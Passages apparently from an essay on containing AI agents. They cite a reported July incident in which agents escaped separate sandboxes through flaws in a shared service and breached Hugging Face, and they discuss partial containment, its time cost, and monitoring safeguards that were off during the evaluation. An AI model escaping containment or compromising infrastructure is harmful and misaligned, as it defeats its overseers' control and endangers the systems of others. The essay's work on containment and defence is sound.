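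The agents in the July incident were in separate sandboxes but escaped by exploiting flaws in a service they shared. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, September 2026) reported that AI laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

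A powerful component therefore needs its own containment, but it may need less access than the whole system would. The design component could work offline with a specification and a simulator, while other components dealt with customers and suppliers. The developer could then contain the design component more strictly than the rest.

The time saved by strictly containing only one component depends on how much of the work that component does. Suppose strict containment makes a component take three times as long. If the component accounts for 10% of the original time, the whole job takes 0.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 times as long. If it accounts for 90%, the job takes 0.1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 times as long, which is only slightly better than the 3 times it would take with the whole system strictly contained.

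A developer can also add safeguards that don't depend on the sandbox. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a test based on the incident, it also found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT models could make attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less frequent. Neither safeguard was active during the original evaluation.

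These measures can keep a component from reaching other systems, but its designs still have to leave the sandbox to be useful. A customer who can't check the designs is in the same position as Alice, however carefully the developer has separated the components.
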